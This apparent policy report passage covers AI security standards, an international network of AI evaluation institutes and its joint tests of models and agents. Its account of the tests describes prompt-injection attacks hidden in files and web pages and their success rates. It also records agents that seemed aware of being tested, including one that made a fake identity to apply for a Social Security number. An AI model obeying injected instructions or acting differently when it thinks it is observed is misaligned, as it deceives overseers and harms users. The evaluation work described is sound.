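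ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January and promised a further report on applying its principles to generative AI, covering subjects including deepfakes and copyright. The British technology trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that a document on checking whether organisations meet the standard was still in development. Checking will be difficult because several requirements call for "appropriate" measures or "proportionate" protections, which two auditors could easily interpret differently, although Hall described the requirements as "clear, testable".

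### Why the British draft moved faster

The maturity of the subject probably mattered most. For decades, organisations have kept inventories, controlled access to their systems and prepared for security incidents. Much of the code adapts these practices to AI, so experts could disagree about the wording while accepting the general approach. NIST's testing framework, by contrast, covers a field where people still use basic terms like "red-teaming" in incompatible ways.

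The British government also had draft principles ready when it began consulting, whereas NIST first asked which topics to work on and then asked about an outline. Counting from the first public draft would therefore be fairer to NIST. On that basis, NIST's documentation standard would match the British pace if SC 42 published it by the end of February 2028. This is possible, but SC 42 would have to work much faster than usual.

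ETSI's procedure also saved time. Its committee could issue a specification before any national ballot, so organisations could use it before the vote on the European standard. ETSI then combined the enquiry and the vote. NIST's drafts have to pass through an American committee before SC 42 considers them, and SC 42 normally collects comments and votes in separate stages.

ETSI was faster partly because it consulted fewer countries. Only European standards bodies vote in the national ballot on a European standard, while the United States, China, India and Brazil all have a vote on SC 42. The UK government nonetheless called the planned document a "global standard", and companies from outside Europe can join ETSI.

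### Could dangerous capabilities go the same way?

A government could reproduce some of these conditions for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a company's network. It could easily prepare a text, since the institutes have written a good deal about their methods and NIST has drafted guidance on benchmarks. ETSI could use the same quick procedure. But the testing methods are much less settled than ordinary security practice. Even 12 weeks might be too long for a specification that named particular tests, since some of the UK institute's findings on Claude Mythos Preview were out of date within a month.

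The British code is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because it mostly concerns a different danger. It sets out how organisations should protect AI systems from attackers, but contains no method for measuring whether a model could attack someone else. Its brief provisions on testing require developers to test what they release as part of a security assessment, and recommend using independent testers with suitable skills. The code does not specify a test, a number of attempts or a passing score. ETSI could agree on the provisions quickly in part because they leave these difficult choices to others.

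The need for secrecy would also be a problem. NIST puts every comment it receives on the public record, which suits an open standard but not a discussion of which biological questions a model should refuse. A government could leave the secret material out of its draft, but the committee would then vote on a method without seeing the parts that determine how difficult the test is.

Rules for reporting tests seem better suited to a government draft. The draft could require testers to state the exact version of the model, the number of attempts, the token budget and whether the developer had removed any safeguards. These requirements don't depend on a particular test, so they would remain useful as models improve. NIST has asked reviewers how to include testing information in its documentation templates. A short reporting standard could probably follow the British route, although, judging by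 NIST's templates, even documentation can take well over a year to draft.

The code contains one similarly durable rule, which recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again.

### Does the first draft decide the result?

Critics can object that a government which writes the draft has already made most of the decisions. Delegates who receive a complete text tend to argue about its wording, and it is hard for them to propose a different structure or ask whether the document should exist. A country with a large technical agency can produce such drafts regularly, while most others can only react to them. The objection is especially strong for NIST, because the US institute, which is part of NIST, is instructed to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

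The British case gives the critics some support. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), a web page published with the code, already gave the number of the future ETSI specification and stated that the code would be its basis. ETSI then changed the provisions very little. It adopted the European standard eight days after the enquiry closed, which left little time for a serious rewrite. The technology department, which had written the original text, also helped organise the British discussions of the draft.

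The usual reply is that standards bodies remain free to rewrite or reject the drafts they receive. NIST expects its drafts to change during formal standardisation. It does not plan to maintain them after submission, and will then have no more influence than an ordinary contributor to a national delegation. In January 2025, the British government promised to update its own code to match whatever ETSI produced, before it knew what ETSI would change.

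ETSI's members may have left the text unchanged because they agreed with it, not because they had no real choice. Agreement is quite likely for advice such as keeping an inventory or preparing for incidents, and critics had already had a chance to object in the 2024 consultation. The change to the list of outside documents also suggests that somebody read the specification critically. But people who answer a British consultation do not represent the Italian or Polish standards body, so their support cannot replace a proper discussion at ETSI.

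The importance of the first draft depends on its contents. A delegation loses little by accepting another country's wording on secure deletion, but it could lose much more by accepting a definition of which abilities make a model dangerous, because that definition might later determine which companies face restrictions. NIST could make such a draft easier to challenge by publishing the main alternatives it rejected, and its reasons, with the draft. Delegates to SC 42 would then know which disagreements NIST had settled on their behalf and could reopen them.

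## The international network of institutes and its shared testing guidance

Governments can also agree on test methods among themselves, without giving a draft to a standards body. Nine countries and the European Union do this through a network of AI safety institutes and similar offices. The members have run three joint tests of AI models, and in July 2026 they published their first guidance on carrying out evaluations. The joint tests showed that competent teams can easily judge the same model differently. The guidance addresses some of the causes but does not cover safeguards or AI agents, the main subjects of the two larger tests.

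### From Seoul to San Diego

In May 2024, leaders meeting in Seoul said they intended to create an international network for AI safety science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor any Latin American country belongs.

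The US institute hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the Network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. By then the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names.

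The British and US governments describe the Network's purpose differently. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US institute with founding the Network and says the institute seeks practices there that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Network's technical advice barely reflects these aims, since evaluators have to keep good logs whatever values a government holds. But the aims could make countries outside the Network less willing to adopt its methods.

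### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used three benchmarks and that the American institute ran one of them in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba and Swahili.

The second exercise, in February 2025, had a cyber security strand and a larger strand on whether models' safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the language strand. Singapore's institute tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with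 crimes, copyright violations or finding private information. Others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third model graded the answers, and people at the institutes then graded them too.

The human graders accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were usually a little worse in other languages than in English, and the safeguards against trick instructions were the weakest. Japan's institute found that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of this weakness. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

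In July 2025 the members tested AI agents. The UK institute led a strand on cyber-attacks, and Singapore led one, in nine languages, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in the Singapore-led strand. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. In the third, the request was harmless, but the agent could make a dangerous mistake, such as sending information to someone with the same name as the intended recipient.

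The larger of two models passed 46 per cent of these tasks on average, and the smaller passed 23 per cent. Pass rates were generally lower than in the conversational test, but they measure competence as well as safety. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or by using a tool incorrectly, and about 30 per cent of attempts at harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry out the task. Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language, so a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

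The tools were simulated, which prevented real harm but made the tests easier to recognise. Some agents seemed to realise they were being tested. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly". An evaluator can't tell from this whether the agent would have done the same with a real application form.

### What the smaller institutes contribute

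The table shows the main contributions to the two larger exercises, excluding those of the British and American institutes. It draws on both test reports and on Adan and colleagues' review of who did what.

| Member | Languages and cyber security, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the language strand; ran the tests in all ten languages; wrote the grading guide | Led the fraud and leakage strand; ran its main tests |
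| Japan | Co-led the language strand; translated a Japanese dataset into ten languages; ran its own tests in Japanese | Checked the English grading; translated and graded Japanese |
| South Korea | Graded Korean answers | Tested the effects of model size and of a setting for randomness |
| France | Supplied a cyber security benchmark; graded French answers | Added tasks; tried different instructions for the grading model |
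| Canada | Translated and graded Cantonese and Farsi; analysed Telugu | Translated and graded Farsi; analysed records of the cyber tests |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber security tests; proposed extra measures |
| Kenya | Graded Kiswahili answers | Wrote ten new fraud tasks; translated and graded Kiswahili |
| EU AI Office | Commented on the cyber analysis | Ran cyber security tests |

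The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenyan staff wrote tasks about phishing and impersonation for the agent test, so it covered dangers that matter in Kenya, but Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading guide. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya gained some influence over the content but not the means to repeat the evaluation independently.

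Lack of money does not fully explain this division, because Canada also has no recorded model runs. The two institutes may have agreed to concentrate on languages, and Adan and colleagues accept that published reports cannot settle the question. Whatever the reason, the consequences are uneven. In the agent test, automatic grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network has no Indian member to notice problems with the first two. The institutes with the software and staff made many of the decisions in the joint exercises, whereas a country on the ISO/IEC committee has a vote on a test method even if it lacks suitable computers.

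### Why testers disagreed

Japan and Australia repeated parts of Singapore's language test with the same settings but slightly different software or hardware for running the models. This was the closest the Network came to a controlled comparison between laboratories, but the report's main text does not compare their scores with Singapore's. It states only that repeat runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis.

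The results for the trick instructions can be roughly compared. Japan's figures imply that one model resisted about 36 per cent of the attacks in Japanese. The joint analysis gives a single approximate figure for Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, which is about 50 per cent for at least one model. The figures may come from different runs, graders or definitions of success, so the gap does not prove that the laboratories' equipment produced different results. A common report format would have made the reason easier to find.

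The effect of grading is clearer. Japan's institute compared human and automatic grades for one model's answers to 400 prompts. People judged 81 answers unacceptable. The grading model rejected 41 of these and no others, so automatic grading gave a failure rate of 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for human grading. The grading model was therefore useful for finding some of the bad answers, but not for estimating how many there were.

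In the language test, human and automatic grades differed most for Japanese, on 18.9 per cent of answers. A common problem was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. The grading model often passed such answers because of the warning. In the agent test, human and automatic grades differed for between 15 and 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the language and the grading model. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human graders counted this as a failure, but the grading models sometimes passed it.

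The human graders also disagreed with one another. Four Korean reviewers reached different conclusions in several cases, and individual reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. French and English graders read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

Local law also complicated the testing. Canada's institute judged Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was already out of copyright. A prompt about copying the poem therefore did not test whether a model would help with piracy.

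Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the differences between grades in English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers. This supports the general finding that safeguards vary by language. By their estimate, the graders could still account for up to a fifth of the differences, enough to mislead someone comparing two laboratories with similar results.

A common method can remove some of these differences by setting one rule for grading answers that give a warning followed by harmful instructions. But if the rule is wrong, graders who follow it can all make the same mistake. For example, one model explained how to make fake videos of a public figure to spread false news, and added a warning. The Canadian grader followed the joint guide and marked the answer acceptable, but considered the rule questionable. People therefore need to question the rules of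 a common method as well as apply them.

Joint tests can also show which details a common method does not need to specify. South Korea's institute ran the agent test five times at each of 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1. It found no significant difference. The result applies to only one model, but similar experiments could keep a standards committee from spending time on settings that hardly matter.

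### Eight agreements and five open questions

The members turned their San Diego discussions into a short list of principles in February 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post on UK AISI's website, lists eight areas of agreement.

1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
2. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
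3. They should match the test to its purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
5. They should report each evaluation separately and explain how they drew out the model's abilities.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to people who are not specialists.
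7. They should estimate uncertainty and design tests that reflect real conditions.
8. They should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to this, which probably helped ten governments agree. The principles are still useful, because published evaluations often lack some of this information. But like the EU code, they leave evaluators free to choose the number of attempts and the amount of computing power.

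Members of the network and people from industry had not settled whether every evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. They also wanted to know what evaluators with limited resources should do first, how much evaluators should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

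Three institutes offered answers to some of these questions in July. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) recommended starting with the decision that the evaluation should inform. Evaluators would run light tests first and go further only if the early results could change that decision. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic environments, with both automatic and human grading. Canada's institute defended selective disclosure. The Network has not adopted these views as common rules.

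The disagreement over report templates suggests that even rules for reporting tests may be hard to standardise. Participants in San Diego agreed that templates could help, but not on how much freedom to leave the evaluator. Evaluators using a loose template could omit the details that explain a difference between scores, while a strict template might have no place for an unusual but important test.

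### From an objective to a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, about seven months after its San Diego meeting. The document covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on the same subject, and is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

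Suppose a pharmaceutical company asks an evaluator which of two models would be more useful to its chemists. The evaluator first writes down this objective, because a test for choosing a product may differ from one for finding dangerous abilities. The evaluator then defines the "construct", the specific ability to measure. "Good at chemistry" is too vague, so the evaluator might write "able to answer graduate-level questions about organic chemistry" instead, and should also say what this leaves out, such as laboratory skills.

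The evaluator then looks for a benchmark that measures this ability. If both models answer almost every question correctly, the benchmark cannot show which one is better. The evaluator should read some of the questions, check how the benchmark grades them, and consider whether the models might have seen the answers during training. A comparison with human chemists would help the company judge whether a score of 60 per cent is impressive.

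The protocol sets out how the evaluator will ask the questions and score the answers. The Network wants evaluators to grade both models the same way, but allows them to prompt each model differently if the aim is to find out what each can do. If the company plans to use one fixed prompt for both, the evaluator should test them with that prompt.

In the next step, capability elicitation, the evaluator should adjust the prompts and settings on different questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise the prompt may suit the test questions and produce a score that the model can't match on new ones. The Network considers adjusting on the test questions one of the most common and serious mistakes in capability elicitation.

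As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustments and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This works well for a large benchmark, but if there are only 100 questions, the final score may be based on 25 of them. If a model answered three quarters of those correctly, its score would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The Network accepts that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages.

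During the test, the evaluator should record the full inputs and outputs, the exact model version, the company running the model and all the settings. Different companies can run the same model with noticeably different results, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power. Without these records, nobody can work out later why another laboratory got a different score.

Debugging continues throughout the test. The evaluator reads transcripts to find misunderstandings, unnecessary refusals and cheating, such as searching for the answers online. Small trial runs can reveal these problems before the evaluator pays for the full test. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades. In the Japanese results, automatic grading alone would have halved the apparent failure rate.

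### One model with two scores

Two evaluators can follow much of this advice and still publish very different scores. Suppose both test the same model on the same 100 chemistry questions. With a clear prompt, the model always answers 60 correctly, gets another 30 right half the time and never solves the last 10. Its expected score from one attempt at each question is 75 per cent.

| | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
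|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standard wording | Improved on separate questions |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | 20 | None |
| Attempts per question | One | Three |
| Rule for success | The answer is correct | At least one answer is correct |
| Expected score | 60 per cent | About 86 per cent |

The first evaluator's standard prompt causes the model to refuse some questions and answer others in a form that the grading software cannot read. If these 20 lost questions are typical of the whole set, the model loses 15 correct answers. The second evaluator avoids this loss and also allows three attempts. This gives the model a seven-in-eight chance of solving each of the 30 uncertain questions at least once, which adds about 11 more correct answers.

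Both scores are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things, and the 26-point gap between them is too large to put down to chance. The chemists' company would probably learn most from a single attempt with the prompt its staff will use. Three attempts might be better for someone studying misuse, as long as a criminal could recognise the correct answer.

The score depends on the rule for success as much as on the number of attempts. If the second evaluator required at least two correct answers out of three, the expected score would fall back to 75 per cent.

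Under the guidance, both evaluators should explain their choices, so a careful reader could find out why the scores differ. The Network does not set the number of attempts or a single rule for success. This flexibility helps evaluators with different purposes, but a buyer still cannot compare the two headline scores directly.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network excludes several important kinds of evaluation from this document:

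- red-teaming and other tests of a model's safeguards;
- tests of AI agents;
- assessments by experts of whether a model can do specialised work;
- tests of a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave as well as what it can do;
- human uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, a new field that the Network leaves to other researchers.

It also gives no advice on designing a new test or interpreting the results, and has no separate section on the February principle about languages and cultures.

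Starting with a narrow subject makes sense because the Network expects new evaluators to begin with automated tests, and the American draft gave its members something to build on. Agent testing was also still unsettled in 2025. In the Network's own exercise that year, the institutes had to redesign tasks, tools and grading instructions as they went along. A joint text on agents might have contained little beyond general advice or, worse, recommended methods that soon proved wrong. The Network refers evaluators to other publications on the subjects it leaves out.

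One criticism of the guidance is that it avoids the most urgent problems. It appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A high score on chemistry questions does not show whether a model would help a poisoner, whether its safeguards would prevent that, or whether an agent would take dangerous action without being asked. The members had already done some joint testing of safeguards and agents, and could have published provisional advice with clear warnings.

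Both views have merit, but the narrow scope will do less harm if the next document comes soon. After the Seoul meeting, the AI Security Institute said that the members would give particular attention to agents in further guidance. The members have limited recent shared experience to draw on, since Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025 when they checked in October 2026.

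### Two readings of the new name

"Measurement, evaluation and science" arguably describes the Network's work more accurately than the old name did. None of the three joint exercises certified a model as safe, and both larger reports treat improving test methods as more important than the scores. A neutral name may also have made it easier for the American government to stay in the Network after it removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Without the United States, the other members would have lost access to much of the best technical experience with frontier models.

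A less favourable reading is that the members have given up a shared purpose to avoid disagreement. People can measure a model to protect the public, to sell it or to compete with another country, and the new name does not indicate which of these purposes the Network serves. The July guidance presents outside evaluation largely as support for "trusted adoption", and the members have left open whether evaluations should be tied to a theory of harm. Under the old name, the two larger exercises tested for fraud, privacy violations and help with crime.

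The network's emphasis has changed, but it has not abandoned safety. Its guidance lists the risk of cyber misuse as one possible reason for an evaluation, and the advice on drawing out a model's abilities helps evaluators find dangerous ones. The next joint tests will be better evidence of the network's priorities than its name. If they cover agents and safeguards again, the members will have kept the most important part of their earlier work.

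### Agreement without a standards vote

The July document is best-practice guidance from a group of governments. No standards body has voted on it, and no law requires evaluators to follow it. It has no conformity scheme, so evaluators can claim to follow it without an accredited auditor checking. Most of its advice uses "should", and it sets no minimum requirements that would make an audit straightforward.

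The guidance may still become influential, because several of the institutes that wrote it also test models, advise ministers or help companies choose test methods. It notes that the EU code requires valid and reproducible evaluations, so an evaluator working for a developer could cite the guidance to the AI Office as evidence that its method is sound.

The Network's links with the standards bodies appear to be informal. The guidance does not mention ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC, and it includes no plan to send them the text. In July the UK institute acknowledged that future work would need coordination with standards bodies, but it did not describe any arrangement for this. The clearest link is still the ISO/IEC project on testing generative AI, which Singapore leads. The project's proposal cites the Network's first two joint exercises.

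The members published the guidance 20 months after the Network's first meeting, which is faster than an ISO/IEC committee usually works. But only ten members had to agree, and countries outside the Network had no vote on the text.

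## Proposals for dividing work between institutes and standards bodies

Researchers began suggesting how to divide the work on AI testing before the Network first met in November 2024. Some wanted the institutes to set standards themselves, while others wanted standards bodies to write general rules and the institutes to supply the detailed tests. Most of these proposals depend on the institutes keeping their mandates, friendly governments wanting common rules, and test methods being nearly ready to standardise. Events in 2025 and 2026 have weakened all three assumptions to some degree.

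### Fort's three arrangements

Fort rated three arrangements for setting standards on their expertise, responsiveness and legitimacy. Expertise means enough technical knowledge to write feasible, specific requirements, so that an auditor can check objectively whether a company meets them.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Fort's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
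| Like-minded | Institutes of the 11 Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| US–China | The two countries, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global | The members of SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

In the like-minded arrangement, the institutes would agree on standards among themselves through the Network. A small group with similar values could work quickly and revise its standards often, which suits test methods and rules for how companies manage risk. But most members are rich countries, so China and others might reject the standards, and the established standards bodies might resent losing their leading position. Fort still thinks other countries could copy the standards, especially if members made them binding at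 home.

In the second arrangement, the United States and China would negotiate a basic level of safety. Other Seoul signatories could mediate, but China might hesitate to join a forum full of American allies. The two countries could then negotiate alone. Fort recommends this arrangement for management standards, such as plans for handling incidents, because these standards would also build trust. The talks would probably take place behind closed doors and leave out industry, civil society and most of the world. Fort considers American suspicion of China's conduct in international organisations the main obstacle.

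The global arrangement would use SC 42 as it is. Institutes would advise the national standards bodies that vote there and might get their own experts nominated to working groups. Fort considers this the easiest arrangement to set up but rates its expertise as low, because national standards bodies are generalists that depend on outsiders, often companies, for technical advice. The arrangement suits shared terminology and interface standards, which lose much of their value if half the world doesn't use them.

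Fort regards the three arrangements as complementary because they suit different standards. A definition can wait a few years for wide agreement, but a threshold for dangerous abilities may be needed before the next model comes out. The institutes could also agree on a test method among themselves and submit it to SC 42 later. They would take part in all three arrangements, which would help keep the resulting texts consistent.

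That would be a lot of work for a few small organisations. The US institute, for instance, would have to negotiate with its allies and with China while advising the American delegation to SC 42. Some of Fort's examples are also doubtful. She suggests that SC 42 could standardise methods for explaining how a model arrives at its outputs (interpretability), but NIST's 2024 plan listed this among the subjects needing more scientific work first. She assigns management standards to the smaller groups, although SC 42 had already published one, ISO/IEC 42001.

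### Leading-edge and trailing-edge work

In June 2025, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* by Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi proposed a different division. They interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work on competing documents, and focused on fairness in large language models.

Fairness is hard to standardise, partly because countries define it differently. Under the American "four-fifths rule", an employer may be discriminating if it selects people from one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most favoured group. One interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. Another difficulty is that many existing standards suit systems that sort people into categories, such as "interview" and "reject", where a tester can compare the rates for different groups. Newer systems such as chatbots produce text, so they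 can also treat people unfairly through stereotypes in their answers.

Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the established standards bodies with faster organisations, as happened with the internet. ISO tried to write internet standards, but the industry supported the newer Internet Engineering Task Force. Internet companies had a strong commercial reason to cooperate because their equipment had to connect. An AI developer can sell a chatbot without agreeing with its competitors on a safety test, so safety standards need outside pressure. The established bodies can help apply that pressure because governments recognise them and auditors already certify companies against their standards.

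Roberts and Ziosi also considered having the standards bodies work faster. ISO and IEC already have fast-track procedures, and an outside organisation can submit its own text for approval as a "publicly available specification". An institute could perhaps use this route for a test method. But Roberts and Ziosi think such procedures are still slow compared with the pace of AI development and could let companies push through texts with less scrutiny. The shortened procedure for European standards drew similar objections four months later, which gives some support to this concern.

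Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that standards bodies concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, established ones that experts understand well enough to agree on, and mainly write standards for processes and management. Safety institutes and industry groups would handle "leading-edge" technical issues, such as how to evaluate the newest models. Roberts and Ziosi call these institutes and groups "regulatory intermediaries", organisations that help turn a general rule into something a company can follow.

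A standard for shipping containers can give the dimensions and strength requirements a manufacturer needs. In their view, a standard for advanced AI needs to be supplemented with more detailed material, such as MLCommons benchmarks, which could form part of an evaluation process that the standard describes.

SC 42 might require developers to test a model's hacking ability on a suitable set of tasks before release and to report the number of attempts and the token budget. An institute would supply the tasks and replace them when models began to solve them all. The standard could then stay the same for years, even if the institute changed the tasks every few months.

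Connecting the two documents is difficult. If the standard refers to one dated version of the tasks, that version may soon be useless. If it refers to the institute's latest version, the institute can make the requirement stricter or weaker without a vote. ETSI solved a similar problem in its AI security standard by making company documents optional reading, but that would not work here because a company cannot run a hacking test without the tasks.

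Roberts and Ziosi agree with Fort that institutes should contribute their expertise. But Fort would have small groups of governments write management standards, whereas Roberts and Ziosi consider this work the standards bodies' main strength. The record so far supports Roberts and Ziosi, since SC 42 has published a management standard that companies use but has not finished its detailed guidance on testing generative AI.

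Their interviews are less informative about dangerous capabilities than about fairness. People can reasonably disagree about what is fair, but whether a model took over a simulated network is mostly a factual question. The argument about speed applies to both subjects, but for dangerous capabilities, the argument about conflicting values applies mainly to how much danger a society should accept.

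### What the institutes should do together

Adan, Guest and Araujo gave the Network a more modest role than Fort did. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 commentary published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), they described it as a place to build agreement that could later contribute to formal standards. They suggested starting with safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will reduce risks as their models become more capable. Institutes could test whether the promised measures work and agree on what a serious framework should contain.

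Adan and colleagues would not have the Network decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values more than evidence. This conflicts with Fort's suggestion that like-minded institutes set safety thresholds. An institute's staff can measure how often a model helps an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable, although in practice they come close to deciding when they call a result alarming.

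The IAPS plan also has three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with full votes. Countries just starting work on AI safety would be associates, and companies, universities and international organisations could be observers. Companies would have no vote, and could join working groups where their knowledge was useful but not groups that set priorities. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network, because the information is sensitive and members differ in their security and legal powers.

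CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a 2024 report from a Washington think tank with support from Microsoft, recommended that the Network do a few projects well and then develop a common approach to testing. The Network has roughly followed this advice, running three joint exercises before issuing its first guidance. CSIS also warned the Network not to duplicate the work of ISO and other international organisations, and suggested that it provide them with technical expertise.

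CSIS wanted members that contributed more time, money and expertise to have more say in the Network, which would probably have put the United States and Britain in charge. ISO gives each participating country one vote, whatever it contributes. The CSIS rule would reward countries for useful work, but countries with small budgets would have less influence over methods that might later apply to their companies.

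CSIS compared the institutes with the US agency that crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. Buyers pay attention to the ratings, so manufacturers have an incentive to make safer cars. AI developers could have a similar incentive if customers preferred models that did well in government tests. But a good crash-test result supports a fairly definite claim about a car, while *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify an AI system as safe.

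*AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in an Oxford workshop suggested institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate outside organisations. Coordination could suit an institute with few staff, because the institute could oversee private evaluators instead of running every test itself.

The workshop also discussed regional institutes. Scholefield and colleagues summarise the reasoning that some tests need so much access or such high security clearance that an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other countries would then have to accept its results, and regional institutes could help countries without their own testers. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when Anthropic gave American testers access to Mythos 5.1 but withheld it from British testers.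 Britain could accept the American results without repeating the tests, but it would need to know which methods the testers had used and why those methods were adequate.

The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues goes much further than the others. They want a treaty under which an international network of institutes would oversee the development of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. This would solve the problem of voluntary access, but governments would have to give their institutes powers that so far only the EU's AI Office has, and only in part.

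### How stable the institutes are

Fort noted in 2024 that most institutes would need wider mandates and more staff to set standards, and that both depended on political will. In 2026 the US institute kept its standards mandate but lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. An institute in this position might be unable to publish an update that a global standard relied on. Britain's institute has had steadier funding. In November 2026 the British government gave it the task of presenting new international standards for discussion, which is close to the role Fort wanted for it.

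The subjects an institute covers can change, as can its leaders. In 2025 the British and American governments steered the UK institute and NIST away from bias and inclusion. Standards bodies working on fairness, the subject of Roberts and Ziosi's interviews, therefore no longer have an obvious government partner in either country. MLCommons or a university could do some of the technical work, but a standards body that wants lasting help should not rely on a single institute.

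Standards bodies have an advantage here because a change of government does not dissolve a committee with members from dozens of countries. They could also arrange for a second organisation to maintain a set of tests if the first one stopped. The second organisation would need access to any secret questions, so it would have to be a trusted government or one of a few private evaluators with security clearance.

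### How much friendly governments want in common

Fort expected the Seoul signatories to agree on safety thresholds because they had similar values. By December 2026 they had agreed on how to plan and report some evaluations, but not on how dangerous a model is allowed to be. The EU can now fine developers, while the US institute has instructions to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. American and European officials can still agree that testers should keep good records, because neither side gives up a policy by agreeing to this.

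A common threshold would be harder to accept. Suppose the members agreed that a model should not go on sale if it could take over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. The EU could use the result in an enforcement case against an American company, and the US government would then have helped write a rule that its own institute is supposed to oppose.

The governments' interests also differ over access, as the American export restrictions on two Anthropic models showed in June 2026. Fort's proposed arrangement among like-minded governments is therefore more realistic for test methods than for thresholds, the example she gave. Shared test methods would still be useful because countries with different thresholds can use the same measurements.

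### Whether the tests are ready

Fort counts a subject as mature if research provides enough evidence to standardise it. NIST concluded in its 2025 outline for a testing standard that AI was developing too quickly to standardise specific test methods. Slides that NIST (2026) published from a May workshop on AI in manufacturing still gave 2026 as the target date for SC 42's document on testing generative AI, which looks optimistic.

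People also disagree about what a test result means. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to guide a beginner through making a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and then designing practical tests around it.

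A model's failure on a test can be misleading if the testers do not draw out its full capabilities, and the next version may succeed, as the UK institute found with Claude Mythos Preview. A standard that treated a failure as proof of safety would have to specify how hard testers must try and which version of the model the result covers.

These problems affect specific tests more than the rules for reporting those tests. It is therefore reasonable to assume maturity for parts of both Fort's plan and the plan by Roberts and Ziosi, but not yet for a fixed test of hacking or biological knowledge.

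### Can government experts balance industry?

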